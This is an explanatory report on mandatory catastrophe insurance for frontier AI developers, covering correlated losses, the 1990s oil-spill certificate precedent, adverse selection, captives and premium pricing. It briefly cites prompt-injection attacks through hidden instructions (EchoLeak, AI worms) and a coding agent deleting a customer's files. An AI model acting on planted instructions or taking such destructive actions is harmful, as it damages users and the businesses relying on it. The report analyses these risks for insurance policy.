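The first term, 1/n, shrinks towards zero as the pool grows. The second term comes from losses that insureds share, and it approaches r as more firms join. The table shows the standard deviation of the average loss as a percentage of the standard deviation of a single firm's loss.

| Correlation r | 8 firms | 800 firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 3.5% |
| 0.02 | 38% | 15% |
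| 0.2 | 55% | 45% |

If losses are uncorrelated, expanding the pool from 8 firms to 800 cuts the standard deviation of the average loss per firm to a tenth. If the correlation between any two firms' losses is 0.2, the standard deviation falls only from 55 to 45 percent of a single firm's, and the average loss across 800 firms is about as steady as across five independent ones. For firms that each have a 3 percent chance of a loss per year, a correlation of 0.2 means that a loss at one raises the chance at any other to about 22 percent. A correlation of 0.02 raises it only to about 5 percent, but still makes the pool of 800 four times as volatile as it would be if losses were independent.

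If each of the 800 firms in the earlier illustration had a 3 percent chance of loss, and the correlation between any two firms' losses were 0.2, the standard deviation of their total losses would be about $310 million, compared with $240 million for eight independent developers. These correlations are assumptions. Too few large AI losses have occurred to estimate the real figure, which surely differs from one kind of harm to another.

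The correlation between policyholders' losses is likely to be well above zero, because businesses that deploy AI often depend on the same few models. Leung and colleagues single out this dependence as the clearest new problem that AI poses for insurers. They cite EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that attackers could exploit with hidden instructions, without the user clicking on anything. A flaw like that exposes many of the product's customers at once, whatever industry they are in.

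OpenAI and Anthropic seem to account for most of the frontier AI market, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*. Suppose 800 businesses are divided equally between two suppliers, and their losses have a correlation of 0.2 within each group and none between groups. The standard deviation of the average loss is then 32 percent of the standard deviation for a single firm. With five equal suppliers, it would be 20 percent. Once an insurer has a few hundred policyholders, a new supplier entering the market reduces this variation more than signing up more customers of the existing suppliers does.

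Developers mostly train their own models, so one faulty model is less likely to cause losses at several of them. But they use similar training methods and safety tests, and buy chips and computing from many of the same companies. If a common safety technique has a hidden weakness, several developers could discover it in the same year.

Developers also face the same attackers. A criminal group that gets past one developer's safeguards has good reason to try the same method on the others. The threats that Leung and colleagues list include AI worms, which use hidden instructions to spread from one AI system to another. A court ruling that developers must pay for some kind of harm would also raise the expected cost of every developer's policy at once.

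Covering both developers and deployers could make insurers' worst losses larger. If a hospital's diagnostic model injures patients, they may sue both the hospital and the developer, and the incident would then draw on two policies. Trout's proposal to make only developers liable for catastrophes would avoid this. Insurers could then offer each developer more coverage because they could lose less in total. The proposal suits a narrow mandate better than a broad one, because deployers would have no liability for catastrophes to insure.

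When a coding agent causes an ordinary loss, such as deleting one customer's files, there is little reason to expect another developer's agent to do the same that week. Insuring more firms would therefore make such losses easier to predict. They are also the losses that developers and their customers can most easily bear without a mandate.

### Would insurers supply the cover in time?

A mandate would enlarge the pool only if someone sells the policies. Legislators can't easily order private insurers to do so, and insurers might refuse, as nearly happened with oil tankers in 1994.

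After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, which raised shipowners' liability for spills in American waters. Owners of most vessels over 300 gross tons, and of some smaller ones, needed a certificate of financial responsibility proving that they could pay up to the act's limits. They could qualify with insurance, a surety bond, another company's guarantee or enough assets of their own. The authorities could turn away a ship without a certificate, as the Oil & Gas Journal's *Deadline Near for Compliance with U.S. Oil Spill Liability Rule* reported.

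Most large shipowners bought their pollution cover from protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs, which were the shipowners' own mutual insurers. The clubs had a near-monopoly on inexpensive cover, and they refused to back the certificates. A guarantor had to let victims claim from it directly, and it had to pay even if the shipowner had broken the terms of the policy. The clubs said this could expose them to unlimited liability.

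The Coast Guard rejected that argument in *Financial Responsibility for Water Pollution (Vessels)* (1994), the rule it issued on July 1 of that year. Shipowners could face unlimited liability, for example after gross negligence, but the act limited what their guarantors owed. The Coast Guard also noted that the clubs had long accepted direct claims under an international convention. That convention, however, set lower limits on shipowners' liability, and those limits were almost impossible to break. The clubs seem to have feared that American courts would not respect the limit on a guarantor's liability.

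Many in the industry predicted that tankers would stop sailing to the United States, a scenario that became known as the "train wreck". The Coast Guard thought this unlikely because two new insurers were forming, surety companies had shown interest, and the shipowners could vote to let their own clubs take part. The Coast Guard also staggered the deadlines for replacing about 23,000 certificates. Self-propelled tankers had until December 28, 1994, tank barges had until July 1995, and other vessels could wait until their old certificates expired, in some cases as late as December 1997.

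The supply of cover was still uncertain in the last weeks before the first deadline. In a letter quoted by The Royal Gazette, six members of Congress asked for a delay until insurance was "both affordable and reliable". The West of England club told its members that December that it still would not become a guarantor (West P&I, *OPA 90*, 1994). A scheme called OPAClub collapsed because shipowners could not or would not put up the bank letters of credit it needed (Garfield, *Letters of credit sunk OPAClub*, 1994). Six days before the deadline, only two independent companies, both new and based in Bermuda, were ready to provide the cover (The Royal Gazette, *Full steam ahead for Bermuda pair Shoreline and First Line*).

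They were enough, and the deadline passed "without great drama", as Chris Horrocks of the International Chamber of Shipping told a congressional hearing in June 1996 (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Federal Requirements for Vessels to Obtain Evidence of Financial Responsibility*, 1997). By then the two companies backed about a quarter of all vessels and more than half of the tanker fleet. The Coast Guard had estimated that the certificates could cost as much as $450 million a year in the worst case, but the actual cost was about $70 million. Horrocks knew of no disruption to oil supplies, although a handful of companies still refused to carry heavy oils to the United States.

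But the new companies added little insurance. They required every customer to belong to a P&I club, and the clubs went on paying for spills as before. A lawyer for independent tanker owners told the hearing that the companies' guarantees were "phantom insurance". Horrocks had heard of one case, still in dispute, in which a claimant might call on one of the new guarantors. Shoreline first offered $300 million of primary cover, but most tanker owners had already paid their clubs for primary cover, so it switched to offering cover above the clubs' limits, according to Maritime Reporter (1994).

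This was somewhat unfair, because the clubs normally reimbursed a shipowner only for what it had already paid. The victims of a bankrupt shipowner might have received nothing. The guarantees protected those victims and made existing insurance more dependable, which was part of what Congress wanted, but they did little to enlarge the insured pool.

The cost fell mainly on smaller companies, because the largest could qualify on their own assets. OMI Petrolink, which transferred oil from large tankers to smaller ones and did about $50 million in business, paid more than $1 million for certificates in 1995. Its main competitor insured itself and paid no such premium. A mandate for AI developers that accepted self-insurance or captives could divide the industry in the same way.

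The established insurers eventually took part indirectly. In November 1996, the managers of three clubs helped set up a separate company to issue guarantees, as the UK P&I Club's *US Oil Pollution* (1998) describes. This company could take on direct claims without putting the clubs' own funds at risk. Another entrant, Arvak, had little capital and relied almost entirely on reinsurance, according to the UK P&I Club's *Circular 4/97* (1997). The Coast Guard was satisfied with the reinsurance behind the first two companies, but by the 1996 hearing no major spill had tested it.

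The episode is good evidence that an insurer's refusal before a deadline can be partly a bargaining position, and that a mandate can attract new sellers. It is weaker evidence that sellers would take on billions of dollars of AI risk. The Bermuda companies guaranteed the liability of tanker owners who typically had $700 million of pollution cover from their clubs, so the companies expected to pay only if a club did not. A company that guaranteed a frontier developer's liability would have to expect to pay the loss itself, because the developer would have no comparable insurance.

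Oil spills were also easier to insure. The limit for a large tanker was $1,200 per gross ton, or $120 million for a 100,000-ton tanker, and the government had run similar certificate schemes for 23 years. Even so, the first deadline came more than four years after the act. AI insurers have no such history of claims, and a deadline one year after enactment would give them much less time to prepare.

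Whether enough insurers would sell the required coverage probably depends most on the size of the minimum. At $100 million per developer, the oil precedent would be a fair reason to expect enough sellers. A minimum of $500 million, as in the eight-developer illustration, or $2 billion would exceed what any frontier developer is publicly known to have bought from outside insurers. Trout thinks insurers would almost certainly have to combine their capacity to cover catastrophic AI losses at all. Legislators could give them time to do so by starting with a low minimum and raising it on a fixed schedule. Because there are so few developers to insure, this would help more than staggering deadlines by type, as the Coast Guard did with vessels.

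## Would compulsory cover end adverse selection or fill the first pool with high-hazard risks?

Even if enough insurers agree to sell, the price of cover depends on which developers they insure. A mandate would remove the choice of whether to buy insurance, but developers would still choose how much to buy above the minimum, which insurer to use and, if the statute allows it, whether to use a captive. Trout's 2024 claim that a mandate "eliminates adverse selection" is therefore right only about the decision to buy.

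A mandate could also make the pool riskier without any adverse selection, because some of the riskiest firms may currently be uninsured. This depends mostly on whether the riskiest developers are also the poorest, which is doubtful for frontier AI.

### How hidden risk shrinks a market

Insurers used the term "adverse selection" before economists did. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, gave the first formal account of it, as Siegelman (2004) notes. Akerlof argued that adverse selection explained why people over 65 could not buy health insurance. At any price, those who expected to be ill were the most eager to buy, so insurers had to raise the price, and healthier buyers then left.

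The same process could occur among firms. Suppose a third of firms have expected losses of $1 million a year, a third $4 million and a third $7 million. Each firm would pay up to 25 percent more than its own expected loss for cover, but insurers can't tell the firms apart, so they charge every firm the average expected loss of $4 million. The safest firms would pay at most $1.25 million, so they leave, and the price rises to $5.5 million, the average for the remaining firms. The middle group would pay at most $5 million, so it leaves too. Only the riskiest third still buys cover, at $7 million, although every firm would have bought it at a price that matched its own risk. Economists call this a death spiral. One destroyed a health plan that Harvard offered its employees, according to work by David Cutler and Sarah Reber cited in *Selection in Insurance Markets* (Einav and Finkelstein, 2011).

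A mandate would bring all the firms back into the pool at a price of $4 million each. The riskiest firms would each save $3 million, the middle group would pay $1 million less than cover is worth to them, and the safest would pay $2.75 million more than it is worth to them. The gains exceed the losses, which is the standard economic case for compulsory insurance.

However, Einav and Finkelstein show that the case for a mandate weakens once administrative costs are included. If each policy in the example cost $700,000 to administer, covering the middle group would still be worthwhile, but covering the safest firms would cost $450,000 more per firm than the cover is worth to them, so the mandate would do slightly more harm than good. This calculation counts only the insurance's value to the buyer. Liability insurance also pays victims, so a mandate for AI developers could be worthwhile even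 if no developer wanted the cover.

Akerlof's model has only one kind of policy, so insurers compete only on price. Hendren (2023), in *Adverse Selection*, gives this as the main criticism of the model as an account of insurance. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, let insurers compete on the amount of cover as well. An insurer can now offer a small policy at a low rate per dollar of cover. Safe buyers accept it because they don't expect to need much, while risky buyers prefer full cover even at a higher rate. Insurers can then tell how risky buyers are from the policies they choose, but the safe buyers end up with less insurance than they would like. If an insurer tries to sell everyone the same policy at the same rate, a rival can offer slightly less cover at a lower rate and attract mainly the safe customers.

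A legal minimum prevents developers from choosing very small policies, but it can't stop them from sorting themselves by how much extra cover they buy. Stiglitz, Yun and Kosenko, revisiting the 1976 model, find an outcome in which everyone holds the same basic policy at a common rate and high-risk buyers add a second policy priced for their own risk. The basic policy closely resembles compulsory minimum cover, and adverse selection persists in the second policy.

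### When cautious buyers insure most

In some markets the safest customers buy the most insurance, a pattern economists call advantageous selection. Einav and Finkelstein cite American long-term care insurance, where cautious people are more likely to buy a policy and less likely to enter a nursing home. Cognitive ability seems to explain the pattern in Medigap, the private insurance that supplements Medicare, because people who make better decisions buy more cover and also have lower medical costs.

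Researchers usually test for selection by checking whether, among customers offered the same prices, those with more cover cost the insurer more in claims. The results are mixed across health, life, car and home insurance. A positive result also doesn't prove selection, because customers with more cover might claim more only because insurance has made them careless. Nobody could yet run such a test for AI, because there are at most a dozen or so frontier developers and there have been very few large losses.

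There are two good reasons to suspect that riskier developers want less insurance. First, firms with few assets have little to protect and less reason to take care. The second reason is overconfidence. Trout's 2024 paper describes a winner's curse, in which the most successful developers are likely to be those that most underestimate the risks. If a developer has a 5 percent annual chance of a $500 million loss but believes the chance is 1 percent, a fair premium would be five times what it considers fair.

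Ordinary adverse selection could also occur. A developer may know of a weakness in its model that no outsider has found, and may want more cover before releasing it. But this requires the developer to understand its own risk better than the insurer does. It surely does for ordinary failures, such as a coding agent deleting files, but it may be no better at judging the probability of a catastrophe that has never happened, even though it knows far more about its models.

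### Who joins the first pool

In the earlier illustration, four developers have a 1 percent annual chance of a loss that uses up a $500 million policy, and four have a 5 percent chance. A fair premium, equal to expected losses, is $5 million for the first group and $25 million for the second. Suppose that each high-hazard developer would go bankrupt if it owed more than $100 million, so that is the most it can lose. Without insurance it expects to lose $5 million a year of its own money, so it refuses to pay $25 million. The low-hazard developers are well capitalised and would have to pay for the whole loss themselves. They buy cover at $5 million, perhaps because customers demand it or they want the insurer's help with claims.

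Before the mandate, the pool consists of four low-hazard developers, and the average fair premium is $5 million. The mandate brings in the four high-hazard developers and raises the average to $15 million. If three of the low-hazard developers then switch to captives, one low-hazard and four high-hazard developers remain with outside insurers, and the average rises to $21 million.

The average price in this example rises without adverse selection. The insurers know exactly which developers are risky and can charge each one a fair price. The average triples when the mandate takes effect because insurers begin to cover a different group of firms, but no low-hazard developer pays more. A newspaper might wrongly report that the mandate had tripled the price of AI insurance.

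Adverse selection would appear if insurers could not tell the two groups apart and charged all eight developers $15 million. Each low-hazard developer would then pay $10 million a year more than its expected losses, and could avoid overpaying by insuring through a captive instead. If three of them did so, the price would rise to $21 million, and the fourth would have even more reason to follow. A death spiral could therefore still begin through captives, even though the mandate would stop developers from dropping their insurance.

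The result also depends on the assumption that the risky developers are the poor ones. A developer with $100 million at stake and a potential liability of $500 million would have to pay five times its own expected loss for full cover, whatever the probability of an accident. A poor but careful developer with a 1 percent chance of a loss would therefore refuse a $5 million premium, since its own expected loss is only $1 million. The table shows the average fair premium when the rich developers are the safe ones, as above, and when they are the risky ones.

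| Developers with outside insurance | Rich developers are safe | Rich developers are risky |
|---|---|---|
| The four rich ones that buy voluntarily | $5 million | $25 million |
| All eight, under a mandate | $15 million | $15 million |
| All except three rich ones with captives | $21 million | $9 million |

In the right-hand column, a mandate makes the pool safer, and captives make it safer still.

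It is unclear which column is closer to the truth for frontier AI. Smaller developers may have weaker security and fewer safety staff. But the richest developers tend to train the most capable models, and they have the most users, so they probably have more ways to cause a very large loss. The assumption about assets also fits the leading companies badly. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it would not refuse $500 million of cover on the expectation that bankruptcy would limit what it had to pay. If a mandate covered only the five or so leading developers, hardly any of them would resemble the poor firms in the example. A broader mandate would include more such firms.

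Even among rich developers, a mandate could make the pool riskier if overconfidence now leads careless developers to decline cover that careful ones buy. But current policies almost certainly exclude most catastrophes for all of them. If a mandate required insurers to cover those harms, careful and careless developers would enter that part of the market together, and the first pool would have the average risk of the companies that the law covers. The added harms would still make it riskier than the business insurers write today, which is a safer prediction than one about which firms would join.

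### The choices a mandate leaves open

A developer that must hold $500 million of cover can still ask for $1 billion. The insurer would have to consider whether the developer is cautious or is about to release something that worries its own engineers. If insurers suspect the second, they will charge more per dollar for the extra cover, and careful developers will tend to buy only the required minimum.

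Dutch health insurance has this structure, with compulsory basic cover and optional supplementary policies for things like dental care and physiotherapy. Insurers are allowed to price supplementary policies by risk, but many still charge everyone the same because of social pressure. *Can premium differentiation counteract adverse selection in the Dutch supplementary health insurance?* notes that theory predicts adverse selection under these conditions. A wider review, *Navigating adverse selection and moral hazard in health insurance*, concludes that selection "follows whichever margin is left unpriced". In Australia, Chile and Germany, for instance, high-risk people are concentrated in public pools, where premiums don't depend on individual risk.

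Buyers also switch insurers much more readily than they give up insurance. *Is the ACA's Individual Mandate Helpful or Harmful?*, a study of the health insurance exchanges in California and Washington, estimates that a $100 rise in one plan's annual premium would cut demand for that plan by 20 percent. If every plan's premium rose by $100, demand for exchange cover would fall by only 2 percent. A mandate acts on this smaller response, because it affects the decision whether to buy cover at all.

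Careless AI developers would gain most from finding an insurer with lenient inspections. But even when insurers are equally strict, the one that most underestimates a developer's risk can win the business. Suppose a developer's fair premium is $25 million, and five insurers, each making an honest estimate, quote $15 million, $20 million, $25 million, $30 million and $35 million. The developer chooses the $15 million quote. Experienced insurers raise their quotes to guard against this. The danger is smaller if one pool or mutual covers the whole industry, as Trout recommends, because developers then have no cheaper quote to accept.

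Captives are the largest gap. Big companies often use these in-house insurers to satisfy insurance mandates, such as those covering injuries to workers. In the 2025 article, Trout lists several advantages. A captive has lower overheads, avoids an outside insurer's profit margin, can tailor cover to its parent, and can buy reinsurance directly. The parent also has to share less information with outsiders.

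The last advantage could greatly affect selection. Under Weil's proposal, insurers would charge more when they could not see what a developer was doing. A secretive developer with a captive would avoid that charge, as would an overconfident one, which would think any accurate quote too high. Captives would therefore remove rich developers from the pool for a mixture of reasons. It is far from certain that these would mainly be safe developers, as they are in the left-hand column of the table.

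Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, expects smaller rivals to have to go without cover or pay exorbitant premiums. In the eight-developer example, this happens only if insurers charge everyone the same price, or if losing the largest customers makes insurers less willing to enter the market. The second seems quite likely, because an insurer would have to hire AI specialists and build risk models whether it had eight customers or five, and the five would have to bear the whole cost.

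Trout would bar captives and require cover from insurers with strong credit ratings. Legislators could instead accept a captive only if it passed part of the risk to outside reinsurers. If the three captives in the example passed on half of every loss, outside insurers and reinsurers would bear expected losses of $112.5 million on the equivalent of six and a half policies. The average fair premium per $500 million of cover would fall from $21 million to about $17 million. Reinsurers would also have their own reasons to inspect the parent companies.

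### What insurers would need to observe

If each developer's premium reflected its own risk, the make-up of the pool would matter much less. Risk-based premiums reduce cross-subsidy, in which some policyholders pay more than their expected losses so that others can pay less. To set such premiums in the example, an insurer would have to tell a 1 percent annual risk from a 5 percent one.

Past losses would do little to help insurers tell riskier developers from safer ones. A developer with a 5 percent annual risk of a loss has about a 60 percent chance of going ten years without one, compared with 90 percent for a developer with a 1 percent annual risk. Ten years without a loss is therefore weak evidence of safety, and no frontier developer would have the same models at the end of that period.

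Insurers would have to look at the causes of losses instead. They would need to know what a model can do in the hands of a skilled attacker, how often its safeguards fail, who can copy its weights, how closely people supervise its agents, and how many customers use it for dangerous or critical work. Trout's 2026 article points out that much of this is easier to test than nuclear safety was, because red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, is quite cheap. But insurers need access to the model, and Gallagher Re's conclusion that the market could not evaluate frontier models suggests insurers often don't have it.

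AI insurers could borrow methods from two other industries. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US nuclear plants, employs nuclear engineers and adjusts each plant's premium using a rating based on inspections. Cyber insurers once relied on long annual questionnaires but now scan their customers' systems for weaknesses throughout the year, partly with help from cloud companies that already hold the information. They also refuse to cover firms that lack certain protections, such as multi-factor authentication. An AI insurer could likewise refuse to cover developers that lack certain safeguards, without working out an exact price for each one.

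When insurers can't observe how careful a developer is, they use proxies such as company size, scale of deployment and the industries a product serves. Trout argues that these are accurate enough to keep cyber insurance profitable, and that they would at least make developers pay more as they deploy more. But proxies don't reward care. Two developers with the same revenue and number of users pay the same premium, so the careful one subsidises the other. A mandate that relied on proxies alone would leave in place most of the hidden differences in risk that cause adverse selection.

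Imperfect tests would help most low-hazard developers but could hurt some. Suppose an evaluation classifies developers correctly three times out of four. Insurers put three low-hazard developers and one high-hazard developer in the "safe" class, and one low-hazard developer and three high-hazard developers in the "risky" class. The fair premium is then $10 million in the safe class and $20 million in the risky class. The low-hazard developers in the safe class overpay by $5 million each, down from $10 million when everyone paid $15 million. The low-hazard developer in the risky class overpays by $15 million. If it leaves to insure itself through a captive, the fair premium for the three remaining developers in that class rises to $25 million.

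Einav and Finkelstein give a similar example, in which everyone buys insurance at a common price of 6.2 until insurers start to set separate prices for men and women. The price for men then rises to 8, and the lowest-risk men, who would pay at most 7.5, go without. A mandate would keep these men insured, but AI developers under a mandate could still leave the shared pool if they had captive insurers.

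Developers might also supply the missing information themselves. Trout cites a US study in which safer drivers were more likely to let insurers monitor their driving in return for a possible discount, and became 30 percent safer once monitored. A careful AI developer could open its evaluations to an insurer to earn a lower premium, and insurers would suspect that developers that refused were riskier. But some careful developers would also refuse for fear of leaking trade secrets, so refusal would be only a rough sign of risk.

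### What happened in Massachusetts health insurance

The best-known evidence that a mandate can reduce adverse selection comes from Massachusetts, which in 2006 required most residents to hold health insurance or pay a penalty of up to half the price of the cheapest plan on its exchange. Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2015), in *Adverse Selection and an Individual Mandate*, found that premiums and average costs fell significantly in the individual market, where people buy their own insurance instead of getting it through an employer. They estimated that the reduction in adverse selection produced a welfare gain of $51.1 million a year, or 4.1 percent per person.

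Their earlier working paper, Hackmann, Kolstad and Kowalski (2013), describes the method in detail. They used insurers' regulatory filings and a national household survey to compare changes in Massachusetts with changes in other states over the same years. They focused on people with incomes above three times the federal poverty line, because poorer residents gained subsidised cover at the same time.

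| Individual market in Massachusetts | Before the reform | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with insurance | 70.3% | +19.4 percentage points |
| Average annual premium | $5,871 | −$1,143 (19.5%) |
| Average annual claims per insured person | $5,271 | −$621 (12%) |

These estimates come from the working paper and may differ from those in the published article. For instance, the working paper put the gain from reduced adverse selection at $71 million a year, well above the later figure. The estimates are also imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of $271 to $864 for the fall in claims.

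Taken at face value, the figures imply that the newly insured cost about $2,400 a year each, less than half as much as the people who already had cover. Adverse selection would produce this gap, since healthy people had stayed out until the law made them join. Lower claims explain a little over half of the fall in premiums. The rest came from smaller markups, perhaps because the new exchange made it easier to compare plans.

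AI developers might not repeat this pattern. Since 1996, Massachusetts had required health insurers with at least 5,000 members to accept everyone who applied. Insurers in the individual market also had to charge people of the same age the same price, and premiums could vary with age only by a factor of two. These rules made insurance a bad bargain for healthy people, so they had probably worsened the problem that the mandate corrected. An AI insurer can turn a developer away or charge it five times as much as a rival developer. Unless legislators restrict this, there may be no large group of safe, uninsured developers for a mandate to bring in.

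The new customers could also be quite different from those in Massachusetts, who were cheaper to insure than the existing customers. The high-hazard developers in the first version of the example cost five times as much. Unlike health insurance, which pays the buyer's own medical bills, developers' liability insurance would largely pay for harm to others, so a firm that expects bankruptcy to limit its losses has less reason to buy it. Massachusetts residents also had no equivalent of a captive. And Hackmann and colleagues modelled only the choice between having insurance and going without, so their results provide little evidence about selection between larger and smaller policies.

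### What car insurance adds

Compulsory car insurance is closer to the AI proposals in that it is mainly liability cover. It also brings in drivers with few assets, who might otherwise leave their victims unpaid. Drivers can still buy more than the minimum, so researchers can look for selection among people who must all be insured. In a 2000 article, Pierre-André Chiappori and Bernard Salanié found no sign that young French drivers who bought comprehensive cover had more accidents than similar drivers who bought only the compulsory minimum. Einav and Finkelstein describe the wider evidence as mixed, so the French result shows only that a voluntary top-up does not always attract the worst risks.

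Car insurers can limit adverse selection because they have claims records for millions of drivers and know how accidents vary with age, experience and past collisions. When insurers can measure most of the risk, drivers have little private knowledge to act on. AI insurers would have about a dozen customers and almost no claims from which to measure risk.

Compulsory car insurance also creates a problem with drivers no insurer wants. American states commonly use an assigned-risk plan, which divides these drivers among the state's insurers, often in proportion to each insurer's ordinary business. If the plan's rates are too low to cover the claims, insurers recover the difference from their other customers. The plan lets every driver comply with the law, but it can replace adverse selection with an open cross-subsidy.

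A surcharge shared by millions of motorists may be too small for most to notice, but it would be much larger if only a few developers shared it. Suppose insurers refuse two of the four high-hazard developers in the example, and an assigned-risk plan covers them for $15 million each, although their expected losses are $25 million each. The shortfall is $20 million a year, or about $3.3 million for each of the other six developers. If three of those six have captives that don't contribute, the remaining three must pay about $6.7 million each, on top of the premiums for their own risk. A low-hazard developer among them would pay more than twice its fair premium, even if its insurer had measured its risk perfectly.

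## How would insurers price the first policies, and why would prices swing?

Insurers charge more than the losses they expect, because premiums must also pay their staff and investors. For an unfamiliar risk, premiums can be several times expected losses. But insurers have sometimes priced cover too low, then raised prices abruptly when claims arrived. Both could happen with frontier AI, and with only about eight customers, a single claim could change the price for all of them.

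### What goes into a premium

Suppose a developer has the average risk from the earlier eight-developer illustration, a 3 percent annual chance of a loss that uses up its $500 million policy. The expected loss is $15 million a year. Suppose the insurer spends another $3 million on inspections, commissions and paperwork.

Insurers also have to pay for capital. In the eight-developer illustration, they needed to hold about $1 billion. If premiums supply $300 million of this, investors must put up the other $700 million. If those investors want an extra 10 percent a year for risking their money, the total bill rises by about $70 million, or $9 million per developer.

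The last component is the ambiguity loading, the extra premium that insurers charge because the probability of loss is uncertain. Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993), in *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, measured it by asking underwriters to price imaginary risks. One was liability for an underground storage tank with a 1 percent chance of a $1 million leak, so the expected loss was $10,000. When experts agreed on both the chance and the size of the loss, the average answer implied a premium of $17,500. The premium rose to $27,000 when they disagreed about the chance, and to $32,300 when the size was uncertain as well.

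Disagreement about the chance alone therefore added 54 percent. The table applies the same percentage to the AI policy's expected loss and capital cost. The table's other figures are assumptions.

| Component | Annual cost for a $500 million policy |
|---|---|
| Expected loss | $15 million |
| Cost of capital | $9 million |
| Ambiguity loading | $13 million |
| Expenses | $3 million |
| Premium | $40 million (8% of the limit) |

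The loading could be much larger if losses are correlated. In a related survey, actuaries priced warranties on 100,000 computer parts, each with a 1 percent chance of failing. Disagreement about that 1 percent figure roughly doubled the median price if the parts failed independently and multiplied it by nine if they all failed together. An insurer can absorb a wrong estimate for one customer in a thousand, but with correlated losses the same mistake would affect every policy at once.

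Insurers will sometimes refuse a risk whatever the premium. Reinsurers told Kunreuther and colleagues that they would usually accept a risk that was unfamiliar or that experts disagreed about, perhaps at a higher price. But they tended to refuse if they suspected they were missing something important or could not tell how good their information was. Gallagher Re's conclusion that the market cannot evaluate frontier models seems more like a reason to refuse than to charge more.

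These surveys are good evidence that ambiguity raises prices but weak evidence about how much, because the risks were hypothetical and only 9 percent of the reinsurers replied. In a real sale, an actuary may raise the price for uncertainty, and an underwriter who doesn't know this may raise it again.

A cautious price can still be accurate. Trout describes a 1981 study that used nuclear insurers' premiums to infer how often they expected serious reactor accidents. The premiums implied about one accident per 400 reactor-years, while the latest government-commissioned report at the time estimated one per 20,000. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was closer to the true rate.

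### What insurers said they would charge

Insurers told Trout that they might cover catastrophic risks from frontier AI for a premium of about 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit, provided the required cover was no more than a few hundred million dollars. Trout expects that insurers would not supply cover much above $500 million. The table compares the suggested premiums with the usual rates for two kinds of insurance that developers already buy.

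| Kind of cover | Annual premium as a share of the limit | Cost of a $300 million policy |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 0.05–0.5% | $150,000–$1.5 million |
| Technology errors and omissions | 0.3–3% | $900,000–$9 million |
| Catastrophic frontier AI risks | 6–10% | $18 million–$30 million |

The gap is narrower for unusual customers, since very large and complex cyber risks occasionally cost ten times the normal rate to insure. The suggested AI rates are still high. If insurers added as much for uncertainty as the underwriters did for the most uncertain storage tank, a premium of 6 to 10 percent would mean they put the annual chance of a total loss at about 2 to 3 percent.

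These figures came from private conversations in 2025, and no insurer has committed to them. They suggest that insurers would want many times the normal rate. They don't include a price for a $2 billion minimum.

A $30 million premium for a $300 million policy would hardly matter to Anthropic, but it could exceed half the revenue of a developer near the FRONTIER Act's $50 million revenue threshold.

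A developer's premium could also rise because its business had grown. Weil compares AI cover to workers' compensation insurance, where the insurer bases the premium on an employer's estimated payroll at the start of the year and adjusts it for actual payroll at the end. An AI insurer could do the same with computing or usage. If a developer's usage doubled, its premium might double too, even at the same rate per unit of usage.

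### Why the first price could be too low

Insurers entering a new market have reason to charge less than the risk warrants, because they want to win customers and get claims data before their rivals do. According to Trout, they usually begin with small policies and put little effort into modelling the risk, because they expect to learn from the losses. Trout thinks this would happen under a mandate that required only about $100 million of cover, allowed many exclusions and accepted any insurer. With a $2 billion minimum and no right to exclude catastrophes, an insurer could not afford to learn from its losses.

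*Price Cutting in Liability Insurance Markets* (Harrington and Danzon, 1994) examines two explanations for underpricing. One is honest error, since the insurer that most underestimates a risk tends to win the customer. The other is that financially weak insurers have little to lose. They collect premiums now and pay most liability claims years later. If the claims are too large, they fail, and state guarantee funds or the victims bear much of the cost. Sound insurers may match their prices for a while to keep customers whose renewals would be profitable.

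Harrington and Danzon tested whether insurers underpriced through honest error or because they were gambling, using data on American insurers' general liability business from 1980 to 1982. They had no prices for identical policies, so they looked at how much each insurer later had to raise its estimate of claims. The insurers that raised their estimates most had also grown faster, which suggests that they had won business by charging too little. Inexperienced insurers did no worse than others, though they should have if honest error were the cause. Insurers that passed more of their liabilities to reinsurers did worse, and mutuals did better. Harrington and Danzon see this as evidence of gambling, because reinsurance can hide excessive growth from regulators, and a mutual's managers have less to gain from taking such risks.

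A mandate could make this problem worse. A developer that buys insurance only to obey the law has little reason to care whether the insurer could pay a claim, so it may choose the cheapest policy. Trout's proposal to accept only insurers with strong credit ratings would help, but it would leave fewer sellers.

Whether the first policies are priced too low or too high probably depends on how much coverage developers must carry. Insurers would compete to sell small policies with many exclusions, and could easily charge too little for them. Few would compete to sell large policies that had to cover catastrophes, and most of the price would be the ambiguity loading, the extra amount insurers charge when a risk is hard to estimate.

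### Learning from eight developer-years

After a year, insurers would have very little new evidence. The gamma-Poisson model, a standard way to combine an initial estimate with new data, assumes that losses occur at random at a steady but unknown rate. The insurer starts with an estimate of that rate and decides how many years of experience the estimate should count as.

Suppose insurers begin at 3 percent a year and treat that estimate as worth W developer-years of data. One year with eight developers gives them eight more developer-years. The new estimate is

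(3% × W + number of losses) / (W + 8)

The table shows the result for insurers that trust their initial estimate a good deal (W = 50) and for those that trust it much less (W = 10).

| Weight of the initial estimate | After a year with no loss | After a year with one loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50 developer-years | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 10 developer-years | 1.7% | 7.2% |

On a $500 million policy, the expected loss starts at $15 million. More confident insurers would lower it to $13 million after a year without a loss or raise it to $22 million after a loss. Less confident insurers would lower it to $8 million or raise it to $36 million. Both groups would be reacting sensibly to a small amount of evidence.

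Prices would most likely fall modestly after the first year, because a pool with this average risk has about a four in five chance of seeing no loss. After two years without a loss, the less confident insurers would have lowered their risk estimate to 1.2 percent. A single loss in the third year would then raise it to 3.8 percent. In that case, prices would fall gradually and then jump, even if the true risk had stayed the same.

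By contrast, insurers covering 800 independent businesses with a 3 percent annual loss rate would expect 24 losses a year. A 25th would raise the more confident insurers' estimate of that rate only from 3.0 to 3.1 percent.

Better testing would steady prices because insurers would have more reason to trust their initial estimates. An insurer that had examined a developer's models, security and supervision of agents might reasonably give its estimate a weight of 50. But each new generation of models makes past claims less relevant, so the estimate might never settle.

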